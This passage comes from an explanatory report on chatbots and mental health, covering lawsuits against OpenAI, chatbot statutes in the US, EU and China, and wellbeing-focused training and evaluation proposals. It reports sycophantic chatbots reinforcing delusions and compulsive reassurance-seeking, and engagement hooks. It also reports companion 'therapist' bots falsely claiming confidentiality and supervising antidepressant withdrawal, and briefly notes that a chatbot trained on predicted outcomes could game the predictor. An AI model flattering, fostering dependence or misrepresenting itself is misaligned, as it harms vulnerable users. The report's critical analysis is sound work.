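Follow-up identified the one person in acute danger. That person did not respond to calls, emails or texts after a first alert, and answered a text only after a second alert a month later. In the second group, 55 of the 99 people whom clinicians never reached kept chatting with Sona, for a total of 546 conversations. The chatbot might therefore have been the best way to pass them a message from a clinician.

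General-purpose providers have no clinicians to send such a message. Anthropic has internal procedures for judging how specific and imminent a suicide risk is when someone reports a concern about a user, and OpenAI was exploring a network of licensed professionals in August 2025. But their guardrails mostly end with a referral or a notification, and someone else has to take over the care. If the accountant has never named a trusted contact, and she dismisses the hotline card and closes the app, nobody is scheduled to call her the next day.

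## Who is accountable: liability, regulators and statutes

If a clinic knew that the accountant was suicidal and never followed up, her family could sue it for malpractice and complain to a licensing board. ChatGPT has no professional licence that a board could revoke. People who believe a general-purpose chatbot harmed them rely mostly on general law about defective products, negligence and misleading claims, plus a few new statutes about chatbots.

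### The claims people have filed

In a design-defect claim, plaintiffs blame an injury on a choice that the maker built into every copy of a product. Adam Raine's parents argue that ChatGPT was defective because it did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). This is a form of strict liability, so they don't have to prove that OpenAI was careless. California courts also accept a second test, under which the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks once plaintiffs show that the design caused the injury.

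In a petition attached to San Francisco County Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), plaintiffs in eight California cases blamed five design choices: a memory that stores intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, heightened sycophancy, a push towards longer conversations, and constant availability. They also claimed that OpenAI failed to warn users of the risks. A warning helps only if it addresses the actual danger, so a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes would not help the man who asks it every night whether he hit a cyclist, because its answers are correct.

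In a negligence claim, the plaintiff must show that the company didn't take reasonable care. In four of those eight cases, the plaintiffs try a shortcut called negligence per se, in which breaking a protective law counts as carelessness. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reports that the plaintiffs in all four cite the California law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, and that those in one also cite the manslaughter law. They will probably have trouble showing that anyone acted "deliberately", since they have to attribute a chatbot's replies to some person's intention.

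State attorneys general mainly allege deception. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the central charge as making unfounded claims of safety, particularly to parents. Under consumer-protection law, a state can usually win by proving that a company's claims were misleading, without proving that the product injured a particular person, so it avoids most of the argument over what caused a death.

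Other plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence. A July 2026 suit does so on behalf of a man who nearly died, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. Another alleges that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on mental health treatment, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*. Parents also allege that the chatbot planned their daughter's withdrawal from the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

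These licensing claims complicate OpenAI's defense. OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a service because strict liability applies to products. But if ChatGPT is a service that gives medical advice, plaintiffs can argue that OpenAI should meet a professional's standard. Epstein Becker Green's *Built to Blame* describes a similar suit over legal advice, in which an insurer points out that ChatGPT passed the bar exam.

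### The argument for liability and the defences to it

In most of the private complaints, the plaintiffs argue that OpenAI could foresee harm to some users, that its design choices contributed to the harm, that a safer design was feasible, and that the company knew of the danger or misled people about it. Not every claim needs all four premises. Under the ordinary-customer test, for example, plaintiffs can win without proving that a safer design existed.

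OpenAI's October 2025 counts of users who showed signs of suicidal planning make it hard to argue that such conversations were unforeseeable after that date. They are weaker evidence that earlier conversations were foreseeable. Adam Raine died in April 2025, so his parents need to show what the company knew or should have known by then. The family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died in April 2026, should find foreseeability much easier to establish.

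OpenAI responds that it can't foresee what an individual will do. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's argument that it could not have known the plans of the gunman in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the attack. That defence is stronger when a user conceals an intention to attack strangers than when a user repeatedly tells the chatbot that he wants to die.

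The company also blames misuse. It alleges that Adam Raine got around ChatGPT's warnings by pretending to be writing about a character, and it tells users in its terms not to treat the output as professional advice. But manufacturers generally have to design for misuse they should expect, and a teenager disguising a question about suicide as fiction is a plausible example.

OpenAI has relied on its terms before, when the radio host Mark Walters sued it for defamation. It pointed to their warning about invented facts and argued that the person who had prompted ChatGPT knew the claims about Walters were false, according to Ballard Spahr (2024). The company won in May 2025, as reported in Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*. A user in the middle of a delusion is in a very different position from someone who can see that the text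 is wrong.

To prove causation, plaintiffs have to connect a design choice to the chatbot's replies, and those replies to the injury. Training studies help with the first connection by showing that companies' choices of examples and ratings can change how readily a model agrees with users. The second is harder to prove. OpenAI says Adam had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and American courts have traditionally treated suicide, with some exceptions, as a separate act that breaks the chain of causation.

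An earlier illness doesn't defeat a claim by itself, because the product usually needs to have been a substantial factor in the harm, not the only one. The trials that found almost no average effect on emotional health wouldn't settle a case in OpenAI's favor either, because a few people can be severely harmed even when the average effect is small. But the trials don't help a plaintiff prove that he was one of those people.

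A company may argue that nobody chose the words a chatbot wrote. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that "we have no idea, at a specific or precise level" why generative AI makes the choices it does. If engineers can't trace a sentence to a decision, the defective decision may be hard to identify.

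This defence seems weak against claims about general tendencies. OpenAI could not explain every flattering sentence that its April 2025 model wrote, but it could recognise the flattery and withdraw the model. Later models also handle simulated crises much better. The type of claim partly determines whether a jury may use such improvements against the company. California bars evidence of later safety measures when plaintiffs offer it to prove negligence, but its Supreme Court has allowed that evidence in strict-liability cases. So the dispute over whether ChatGPT is a product could also affect what evidence the jury hears.

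The eight states allege that whistleblowers and internal watchdogs gave OpenAI reason to know about dangers it didn't effectively fix. Employees' accounts of a Slack channel about sycophancy also suggest this, but they conflict with OpenAI's account of the April 2025 launch. Lawyers can use discovery, when each side must hand over documents, to find out which account the company's messages support.

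OpenAI's public admissions make it harder to claim that the company hid everything, but they also establish a date by which it knew about the problems. A rule that punished companies too heavily for candour would encourage them to stop publishing unfavourable test results.

**Benefits to most users.** The risk-benefit test lets a company defend a product by showing that it is useful, and hardly anyone disputes that ChatGPT is. But plaintiffs are challenging particular features, not ChatGPT as a whole. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two versions each help a million people, and that the more flattering one contributes to a hundred extra hospital admissions. The million helped can't justify the flattery, because the other version helps them too. OpenAI would have to show that some people benefit from the flattery itself. In Kirk's trial, the relationship-seeking versions were no more helpful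 than the cold ones.

### Free speech and platform immunity

The First Amendment limits American courts' power to punish speech. One lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* argued that people should be free to create works without fear of facing a jury over harm involving "a tiny fraction of the audience". By that reasoning, a novelist whose book distresses one reader in a million shouldn't have to pay damages. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at George Washington University, replied that even if a chatbot's output is speech, it isn't automatically protected, and that some states make it a crime to tell someone to commit suicide.

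The comparison with a novel is weaker when a chatbot replies to someone who has just disclosed a plan to die, because it composes that reply for one person, while a novelist writes the same book for everyone. But a court that held companies liable whenever a conversation about death ended badly could lead them to refuse to discuss death at all, and some people in distress have found such refusals painful.

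Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from most civil claims over content that other people provide. It fits chatbots poorly because the company's own model generates the replies. Social media companies have used the section successfully, and AI companies will probably try it too, according to National Law Review. Plaintiffs respond by suing over design instead of content.

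Sycophancy is hard to classify as either content or design. It looks like content because users experience it as words, but it is also a measurable tendency that training can strengthen or weaken. If courts classify it as content, plaintiffs may be able to sue only over features such as memory, age checks and reminders, which probably contribute less to delusions than sycophancy does.

### Where the cases stood in early December 2026

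| Proceeding | Filed or begun | Latest development |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Product Liability Cases (JCCP No. 5431), San Francisco | Coordinated February 2026 | Grew from 12 cases to 33 |
| Federal suit over a man who killed his mother and himself | Before April 2026 | Judge refused in April to dismiss or pause it |
| Federal suit over the Florida State University shooting | 2026 | OpenAI asked in September for dismissal |
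| Florida's suit, the first by a US state | June 2026 | Proceeding separately |
| British Columbia's suit | September 2026 | Proceeding separately |
| Suits by eight US states | 14 October 2026 | Filed in eight state courts |

Judge Stephen Murphy's San Francisco order of 3 February 2026 brought together cases from four counties so that one judge could handle their shared questions. OpenAI supported the plan, but Matthew Raine and the bank suing over the murder-suicide opposed it. Coordination paused all the cases until a trial judge took over, which most disadvantaged anyone whose case was already moving.

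Judge Ethan Schulman now oversees the coordinated cases. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported 33 cases as of 1 December and said that whether ChatGPT is a product or a service was still a central question. Mathias Habib's father is one of the newer plaintiffs. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents him, filed his suit along with two by adults who say ChatGPT made them psychotic. The three suits include claims of product liability, negligence, invasion of privacy and wrongful death.

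In April, Judge Richard Seeborg refused OpenAI's request to halt the federal murder-suicide suit in favor of a related state case because that case would not resolve every claim, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Neither this ruling nor the coordination order decides whether OpenAI did anything wrong.

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on the same day with the same outside lawyers, and their complaints share long identical passages. They allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT overly agreeable and had it simulate compassion so that users would trust it and spend more time using it, as summarised in People's Daily Online's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). The states are therefore asking courts to treat design for engagement as evidence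 of deception. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent.

OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It added that policy should cover the whole industry instead of one company. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, and the group is much smaller than the 42 who took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta. But the states are building on a recent success. Levy (2026) reported in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that Meta had agreed in August to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety.

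### What courts decided about companion apps and social media

The most relevant earlier ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which a mother brought after her son's suicide. Character.AI argued that its app was a service and that its users had a constitutional right to receive the chatbot's speech. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She accepted that the company could raise its users' rights, but was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

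Conway treated the app as a product only for claims about "defects in the Character A.I. app rather than ideas or expressions", as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. She also kept Google and the app's two founders in the case. She ruled at an early stage, when a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and several others, so no jury tested those allegations.

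Courts have split over whether social media platforms are products. In 2023, a California judge dismissed a design claim against Facebook because the platform was more like a service, while a federal judge in the same state considered separately whether each disputed feature resembled a product. Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who oversees California's coordinated social media cases, rejected strict product liability in October 2023 but let a negligence claim continue. OpenAI could therefore persuade a court that ChatGPT is not a product and still face trial for negligence.

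At least one such case has since reached a verdict. Epstein Becker Green reports that the jury applied product-liability reasoning to algorithmic design. By August 2026, lawyers in Los Angeles were arguing over the second and third test trials from thousands of suits, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos. Fight Bid To Merge 2 Bellwether Trials In LA*.

Addictive design alone may not be enough to support a legal claim, though. A federal court in New York dismissed addiction claims against the betting company DraftKings because the state's product-liability law required a physical injury, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*. Under that rule, the man with OCD would probably have no product claim, because he has lost sleep, money and several hours a night but has no physical injury. Courts are much more likely to hear chatbot cases about deaths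 than about slower harm, which may affect more people.

### Statutes on companion chatbots and AI therapy

Legislators can address harms that lawsuits miss, but they have to define which products their laws cover. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, covers "companion chatbots", defined as systems that can give humanlike replies, meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical help.

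ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini plausibly fall within that definition, even though none of them is sold as a companion, because they can hold a personal conversation and many users return to continue one. The exemption for productivity tools covers chatbots used "only" for that purpose, so a company would struggle to claim it for a chatbot like ChatGPT, which people also use for personal conversations.

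Under SB 243, an operator must have and publish a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm and for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to an AI and should take a break. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

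Most of these duties match what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already do. Making voluntary safeguards mandatory is valuable, but the law measures referrals, not whether anyone got help. It also does little for the man with OCD, who is an adult and never mentions suicide. Legislators removed an earlier provision against rewards that encourage more use.

State laws on AI therapy mostly depend on what a company offers or claims:

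| Law, as enacted in 2025 | What it covers | Likely reach over ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, HB 1806 | Offering therapy to the public without a licensed professional | Limited, because self-help material that doesn't purport to be therapy is exempt |
| Nevada, AB 406 | Claiming that an AI can provide mental health care, or programming one specifically to do so | Limited, unless the company or chatbot makes such a claim |
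| Utah, HB 452 | Therapy-like chatbots that the supplier presents, or a reasonable person would see, as able to treat or help manage a condition | Possibly wider, because users' reasonable beliefs count |

Illinois also bars therapists from letting an AI communicate therapeutically with clients or make treatment decisions on its own, with a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation. A company that built and tested a chatbot for depression might not be able to offer it in Illinois, even though residents could still discuss their depression with ChatGPT.

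The US Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive or unfair business practices nationwide. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta and Character.AI's maker, to explain how they test chatbots for harm to children and teenagers and how they make money from engagement. Companies must answer such orders, but these were part of a study that carried no penalties itself. The answers could still show what staff measured and rewarded, which is the information outsiders most lack.

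### The gap that intended use creates

In the United States, software can be a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) infers intent mainly from labels, advertisements and other statements, though its rules also let it consider a product's design and the circumstances in which the company distributes it. A company that sells a chatbot to treat depression may therefore need the agency's permission, while one that sells a general-purpose chatbot and tells users not to treat it as a source of medical advice usually doesn't.

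People use it as therapy anyway, so the disclaimer changes the company's legal position without necessarily changing what happens at two in the morning.

For *No license required*, Hengesbach and Winters (2026) chatted with five popular "therapist" or "psychiatrist" characters on Character.AI, whose terms forbid creators to make chatbots that give medical advice. All five claimed that conversations were confidential, and two eventually supported the test user in coming off antidepressants under the chatbot's supervision. These were companion-app characters labelled as therapists, so the results don't transfer directly to ChatGPT, but they suggest that a ban in the terms has little effect if the company doesn't enforce it.

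### Rules outside the United States

European medical-device law has a similar gap, because it defines a device's intended purpose by what the manufacturer states. The European Union's AI Act applies regardless of that stated purpose. It prohibits manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and are reasonably likely to cause significant harm, even if the distortion is unintended. It also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The thresholds are demanding, and the ban on manipulation would probably be easier to apply to a companion app that pleads with users to stay than to a chatbot that accurately answers the same question sixty times.

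The new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, settles several points still disputed in American courts. It counts software as a product, including software provided as an online service. Courts judging whether a product is defective must consider its reasonably foreseeable use, and people can claim for medically recognised damage to their psychological health. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. The man with OCD would still have to prove that the chatbot was defective, but he would not need a physical injury to claim.

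In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules that went further on engagement. They would have barred providers of humanlike chatbots from designing them to replace social contact or induce dependence. The draft also included a reminder after two hours of continuous use and a human takeover when a user explicitly threatened suicide. The takeover would provide the follow-up that American providers lack, but it would require much closer monitoring.

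### Whether to close the gap

The best reason to close this gap is that companies now know how people use their products. OpenAI counts conversations about suicide, trains its models with clinicians' help and publishes its models' scores on mental health tests. When a company has done all that, a disclaimer that its product is "not intended for this use" reflects how the company markets the product more than how people use it.

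The gap also puts cautious developers at a disadvantage. A developer that runs trials and states what its chatbot treats becomes subject to medical regulation, while a rival that tests less and makes no treatment claims avoids it. Woebot's founder, Alison Darcy, attributed the closure of its app in 2025 largely to the cost and difficulty of meeting FDA requirements. Some former users may well have moved to a general-purpose chatbot that had not met any of those requirements.

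But medical device regulation would fit ChatGPT poorly. Regulators approve a device for a particular condition, while people use ChatGPT for many different conditions and for tasks unrelated to health. OpenAI also changes the model every few months, faster than anyone can run a clinical trial. Faced with these requirements, the company might train ChatGPT to refuse emotional conversations. Most of Varadarajan's respondents found such conversations helpful, and some would have no one else to talk to.

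The principle would also need a limit. People turn to hairdressers, novels and search engines for emotional support, and nobody proposes that the FDA approve them. A chatbot differs because it replies to what the person has just disclosed, remembers it and is available without limit. A rule could therefore cover only products with those abilities, and only where there is evidence that people use them for support. SB 243 and Utah's law already partly take this approach.

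An intermediate rule seems more defensible than either extreme. Once a company's own data show that many people use its chatbot for mental health support, it could have a duty to those users to test for foreseeable harms before each release, including those that develop slowly, such as compulsive reassurance-seeking. It could also have to report serious incidents and let independent researchers check the results, all without needing medical approval. Full medical regulation would still apply to anyone who claims to treat an illness. Hengesbach and Winters similarly want mandatory safety testing, published results and a ban on chatbots that falsely claim a licence or confidentiality.

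Because this rule's duties depend on what a company's data show, a company could avoid them by not examining the data. To prevent this, legislators would also have to require companies to count users who show signs of illness. That would mean using software to scan intimate conversations, including those of people who turned to a chatbot because they didn't want anyone to know.

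## Designs that aim at long-term wellbeing

Crisis guardrails and lawsuits mostly deal with conversations that have already gone wrong. Other proposals would change what developers reward a chatbot for, or how the product behaves from the first week. The man who asks every night about the cyclist might then get help before he reaches sixty messages. Researchers have tested only a few of these ideas on users.

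### Training on what happens weeks later

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that every provider should offer at least one mode that it trains and evaluates on users' long-term wellbeing. Users would opt in to this mode, and the ordinary chatbot would stay as it is for tasks such as coding or summaries. Within the mode, the user would choose the chatbot's role. A concierge does what the user asks, a collaborator thinks the problem through with them, and a coach challenges them when it matters. When the coach disagrees, it gives a short reason tied to the user's own goals, and the user can overrule it or switch roles.

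A chatbot designed as a concierge would tell the man with OCD that he would have felt the impact. A chatbot designed as a coach, if it knew he wanted to stop checking, could remind him of that goal and decline to answer.

A developer could get some of this with written instructions, but Anderson and colleagues also want to change the training objective so that it rewards outcomes such as less regret or steady progress towards a goal. This raises what machine-learning researchers call the credit-assignment problem. Suppose the man fills in a symptom questionnaire after six weeks. By then he has received more than a thousand replies, any of which might have helped or hurt, and his score may also reflect his job, his marriage and some bad nights' sleep. The developer has to work out from that one late, noisy score which replies made a difference. Thumbs-up ratings arrive within seconds and attach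 to a single reply, so training tends to rely on them instead.

Anderson and colleagues describe three ways around this problem, which differ greatly in the resources they require. The least demanding is to score each reply for behaviour that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as helping the user tolerate uncertainty, or offering sympathy without endorsing the user's version of events. Someone would still have to show that these scores predict how users fare.

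The next option is a value model, a second network that reads an unfinished conversation and predicts how things will turn out. The developer can then reward each reply for the change it makes to the prediction:

$$\text{reward}_t = V_{t+1} - V_t$$

$V_t$ is the prediction before reply $t$, and $V_{t+1}$ is the prediction after it. In an invented example, the man starts with a 40% predicted chance of improving. A plain answer would lower it to 37%, for a reward of −0.03, while encouragement to tolerate the doubt would raise it to 42%, for a reward of +0.02. When the questionnaire arrives, the developer adds a final reward equal to the real outcome (1 if he improved, 0 if he didn't) minus the last prediction. The intermediate predictions cancel, and the rewards add up to the outcome minus the first prediction, so the chatbot can raise its total only by improving the outcome. This protection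 depends on collecting real outcomes. A developer that trained on predictions alone would be teaching the chatbot to raise the value model's predictions, whether or not the man improved.

The most demanding option is to compare whole conversations and train the model towards those that ended in greater clarity or less regret. This avoids having to work out how much each reply contributed, but it requires a large number of outcomes, each of which takes weeks to collect.

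The paper argues for the mode but doesn't report a trial of one. The provider would also lose usage whenever the coach succeeded, because a user who no longer needs to ask sends fewer messages and may cancel.

### Choosing between versions with a follow-up survey

A company could avoid the credit-assignment problem by using delayed outcomes only to choose between finished models. Anderson and colleagues suggest opt-in follow-ups days or weeks after a conversation, first for evaluation and later, if they prove valid, for training. To evaluate a new model, the company would ask a sample of users for consent, give them a short questionnaire, randomly assign them to the current model or the new one, and repeat the questionnaire four weeks later. It would release the new model only if that group was doing no worse than the group using the current one. OpenAI already used most of this design to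 test its April 2025 update, but it compared what people liked and how often they came back.

The number of people required is manageable. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ standard deviations between two groups, a researcher needs roughly

$$n = \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

people in each. For a difference of 0.05, about the size of the smallest effects in the month-long trials, that is nearly 6,300 people per version. If only 30% of those who agreed to take part finished the second questionnaire, the company would need about 21,000 per version. Paying $10 for each completed pair would cost around $126,000, which is very little for a company with a billion weekly users.

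The company should also keep a separate count of the people who got much worse. With about 7,700 people per version, it could detect a rise in their share from 1% to 1.5%. Suicide attempts are much rarer, so a survey of this size could detect only an enormous change in their rate.

The delay is the bigger drawback, because waiting four weeks before each release would give competitors a head start. The company could instead release the new model immediately and keep a random group on the old one, but then everyone else would be exposed to any harm for four weeks before the company knew about it.

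Dropout could also distort the results. People who are deteriorating may stop answering, and if one version drives more of them away, the scores of those who remain will make that version look safer than it is. The company would have to publish each version's dropout rate alongside its scores.

### Taking return visits out of launch decisions

Shi and colleagues found that people's preferences shifted towards AI in the OpenAI and MIT trial. They want regulators to make companies separate emotional support from engagement metrics such as time spent, message volume and return visits. This would require a rule about which metrics can count in favour of a release, but no new technology.

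The rule is hard to apply because companies count return visits by user rather than by topic. Someone who fixes code in the morning and talks about her divorce at night is one returning user. To exclude only the emotional visits, a company would have to classify every conversation. A sudden fall in return visits can also be the first sign that an update has broken something. A workable version of the rule might let staff use return visits to detect faults but never to choose between models.

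Such a rule would have removed one argument for the April 2025 update, but users' ratings also favoured it, so OpenAI might have released it anyway. If a company removes engagement metrics without replacing them with an outcome measure, its decisions will still depend on user approval. In an October 2025 memo, OpenAI set a goal of increasing daily users by 5%, so ignoring a gain of that size would mean giving up growth the company plainly wants.

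### Pushback, distance and prompts towards other people

A chatbot that honestly disagreed with users would probably lose some return visits, since people in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues preferred a sycophantic chatbot to one that criticised them. A chatbot that disagreed gently and gave its reasons would probably lose fewer, though nobody has made that comparison.

Limits on relationship-seeking have better evidence. Based on the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, a company that makes its chatbot less relationship-seeking can expect slightly less engagement and less attachment, but it shouldn't promise happier users.

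Shi and colleagues also propose periodic prompts to take the same worry to a friend, a relative or a professional. Search Engine Journal reported that since October 2025 OpenAI has trained ChatGPT to encourage contact with real people when someone treats it as a main source of emotional support, and that the company expects the same of future models. OpenAI tests whether the model makes the suggestion, but not whether users act on it. Varadarajan's survey linked such suggestions to contact with friends and relatives but couldn't show that the suggestions caused it. A company could cheaply test whether the prompts work by showing them to a random half of consenting users and asking all of them a week later whom they had talked to.

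Chatbots that help users prepare for a difficult conversation may work better than those that only recommend having one. Liu and Ishfaq (2026), in *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?*, asked 17 Americans aged 18 to 25, most with mild or moderate symptoms of anxiety or depression, to design a chatbot for situations such as telling someone close about their mental health. One participant described telling a chatbot how important talks with a particular person usually went, then asking for wording that wouldn't provoke that person and a way to leave if necessary. Another wanted evidence that would help other people recognise what the participant was going through. The study also identified risks that a chatbot may treat very different relationships as alike, leave the user to do all the work of repairing them, or discourage the give and take that friendship depends on. Because the designs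 were imagined, they indicate what people might use, but a trial would be needed to establish whether such a chatbot helps.

Many people start confiding in a chatbot without planning to, so Shi and colleagues propose two notices. The first, at sign-up, would warn that conversations may become emotional and may change whom the user turns to later. The second would appear when a conversation moves from a task to emotional support. This one is better timed, but it would interrupt someone just as they began to confide, so its wording would need testing at least as much as its timing.

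### How much a chatbot should remember

Shi and colleagues want regulators to limit what a chatbot remembers from one emotional conversation to the next, because memory builds familiarity. The evidence for such a limit is thin, since memory made little difference to most outcomes in Kirk's trial. Stored profiles do make many models more likely to agree with users, but a developer may be able to fix that without deleting the profiles.

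A strict cap on memory would also remove useful knowledge. A chatbot that forgets each evening can't detect that the man has asked the same question forty nights in a row. Anderson and colleagues want a wellbeing mode to watch for this kind of pattern, along with growing certainty based on weak evidence, lost sleep, and dependence on the chatbot for ordinary decisions. The chatbot would then slow the conversation down, name the pattern, and ask whether the user wants it to take a different role. A better limit might delete intimate details but keep a short record of patterns the user has agreed to track. Users would lose some of the feeling of being known, which is one reason they keep using the company's product.

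### Teaching people to cope without the chatbot

*Beyond Feeling Better* (Wang, Young and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging emotional dialogue by how well users can still do four things without the chatbot: regulate their emotions, cope with problems, make decisions they endorse as their own, and stay connected to other people. A chatbot that soothes someone every night while these abilities weaken has led them into what the paper calls the "comfort trap".

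Research on emotional chatbots has mostly ignored long-term wellbeing. Wang and colleagues sampled 91 papers and found 60 that built or evaluated a system. Of these, 57 aimed at relief, and only one considered risks such as dependency or what happens when the service ends. None of the 91 measured a user's capacities or followed users over time. The researchers read only titles and abstracts, so they may have missed some measurements, but probably not enough to change the overall finding.

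They also had a language model sort 300 supporter messages from a widely used collection of support conversations. General suggestions made up 22% of the messages. Only 4% helped the person see the situation differently, and 6.7% built the person's confidence in their ability to cope. A chatbot trained on such examples will give a lot of advice but teach few skills.

What the chatbot should do depends on the trouble. Sudden or uncontrollable stress, such as a bereavement, calls for comfort. Settled rumination calls for something more, because repeated reassurance can keep it going. A developer would therefore train the model to tell these situations apart and to offer practice at a coping skill in the second. To keep reliance in check, Wang and colleagues suggest estimating

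$$\text{Dep} = \frac{N_{\text{chatbot}}}{N_{\text{chatbot}} + N_{\text{self}} + N_{\text{people}}}$$

where each $N$ counts the difficult moments that a person took to the chatbot, handled alone or took to someone else. The developer would then maximise the quality of support while holding this share below a limit, and would set minimum levels for autonomy and social connection.

If the man has ten bouts of doubt in a week and takes nine to ChatGPT, his score is 0.9. If he learns to sit through six of them and takes only four to ChatGPT, it falls to 0.4. But it would also fall to 0.4 if he took those six to his wife for reassurance, and his OCD would be no better. The woman who plans her exposure exercises with the chatbot might keep a high score while she recovers. Wang and colleagues accept that reliance means little by itself and want researchers to interpret it alongside changes in capacity.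 No one has yet tested their predictions, including that training purely for preference will produce more dependency.

This approach also calls for planned endings. A user and chatbot might agree on a goal and a review date, practise for eight weeks, then discuss the user's progress and decide whether to stop. Kai's users kept their gains after their programme finished, so an ending needn't undo the benefit. However, a company that sells monthly subscriptions loses a subscriber each time a user finishes successfully. It would lose less revenue if it charged for a completed programme, as a clinic might.

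### What developers' own rules require

The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) forbids the chatbot to engage in any relationship that undermines the user's capacity or desire for human ones. The chatbot may not start flirting or escalate emotional closeness on its own initiative. It must not pursue revenue for OpenAI, and in one example it tells a user who is short of money that the free plan may serve them well. OpenAI gives these rules "root" authority, so neither users nor the businesses that build on its models can override them. The chatbot may also push back politely on requests that harm the user's interests, as long as it respects the user's final decision. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an update in August clarified which relational behaviour is appropriate with teenagers.

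Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values the company wants Claude to have and plays a central part in its training. Anthropic wants Claude to speak frankly, out of real care, and to treat users as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them. When users have thoughts of suicide or self-harm, it also wants Claude to point them towards human support, including trusted friends and family. Frankness and respect for a user's judgment can conflict when the user repeatedly asks for reassurance.

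Outsiders can check some of this by testing replies. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, published OpenAI's own test of 596 prompts covering 225 requirements. A grading model scores each reply from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counts as compliant. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Because the prompts are public, anyone can rerun the test. But it has fewer than three prompts per requirement, weights lapses in style and safety equally, and uses everyday exchanges too short for dependence to develop.

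Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) provide a tougher outside test in *EUDAIMONIA*. They wrote a design code with advice from psychologists and trust-and-safety staff, then searched millions of real messages to ChatGPT for ones that had led it to break the code. They added rewritten versions of similar messages, for a total of 969 opening messages and 3,147 checks. The checks cover flattery, invented personal experiences, hooks that prolong a chat, and offering the chatbot in place of human company.

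Grok-4.7 broke the code in 13.8% of checks, GPT-6 Astra in 19.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 28.6%. These rates overstate everyday failure, since the researchers chose messages that older models had handled badly. Grok-3, which is 19 months older than Grok-4.7, failed 67.3% of the checks, so a developer can change this behaviour quickly. Giving Claude Opus 4.6 more time to reason made no difference, which suggests that its failures come more from the goals it learned in training than from too little reasoning. Across all 26 models, the failure rate on checks about replacing human relationships was 63%, among the highest for any type of check.

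Developers could have trained on the public messages, so Huang and colleagues kept 229 longer conversations secret. Grok-4.7 and GPT-6 Astra came first and second on these conversations too, with failure rates of 20.1% and 24.0%. Two older Claude models that had ranked fifth and sixth on opening messages fell to 11th and 14th.

Tests of a chatbot's replies can't show what the company rewarded in training or why it chose one model over another. OpenAI has pledged to optimise for users' benefit over revenue or unhelpful time on site, but an outsider would need launch records to check whether it has kept that pledge. Anderson and colleagues ask providers to disclose what each mode optimises for. Shi and colleagues go further and would require large platforms to publish independent audits of whether heavy emotional use is associated with loneliness and less human contact. Those audits would still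 need randomised comparisons to isolate the chatbot's effect. An auditor with access to launch decisions could more simply read the last ten and check whether the company ever put return visits ahead of a warning about wellbeing.

### Objections

One objection is that it is paternalistic for a chatbot to withhold an answer from an adult for their own good. Anderson and colleagues reply that users choose the mode, see the reasons for any pushback and can overrule it, but they concede that defaults and labels still steer people. Ordinary chatbots also steer people, without telling them, towards whatever earned approval in training.

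Consent creates a different difficulty, because the man can switch from coach to concierge at midnight and get his answer. The woman with the same fear dealt with this by telling her chatbot in advance not to answer. A wellbeing mode could let people set such rules while calm, then make them wait before lifting them. This would restrict users, but they would have chosen the restriction. OpenAI's rule about respecting a user's final decision doesn't make clear whether the chatbot should follow the decision made in the afternoon or the one made at midnight.

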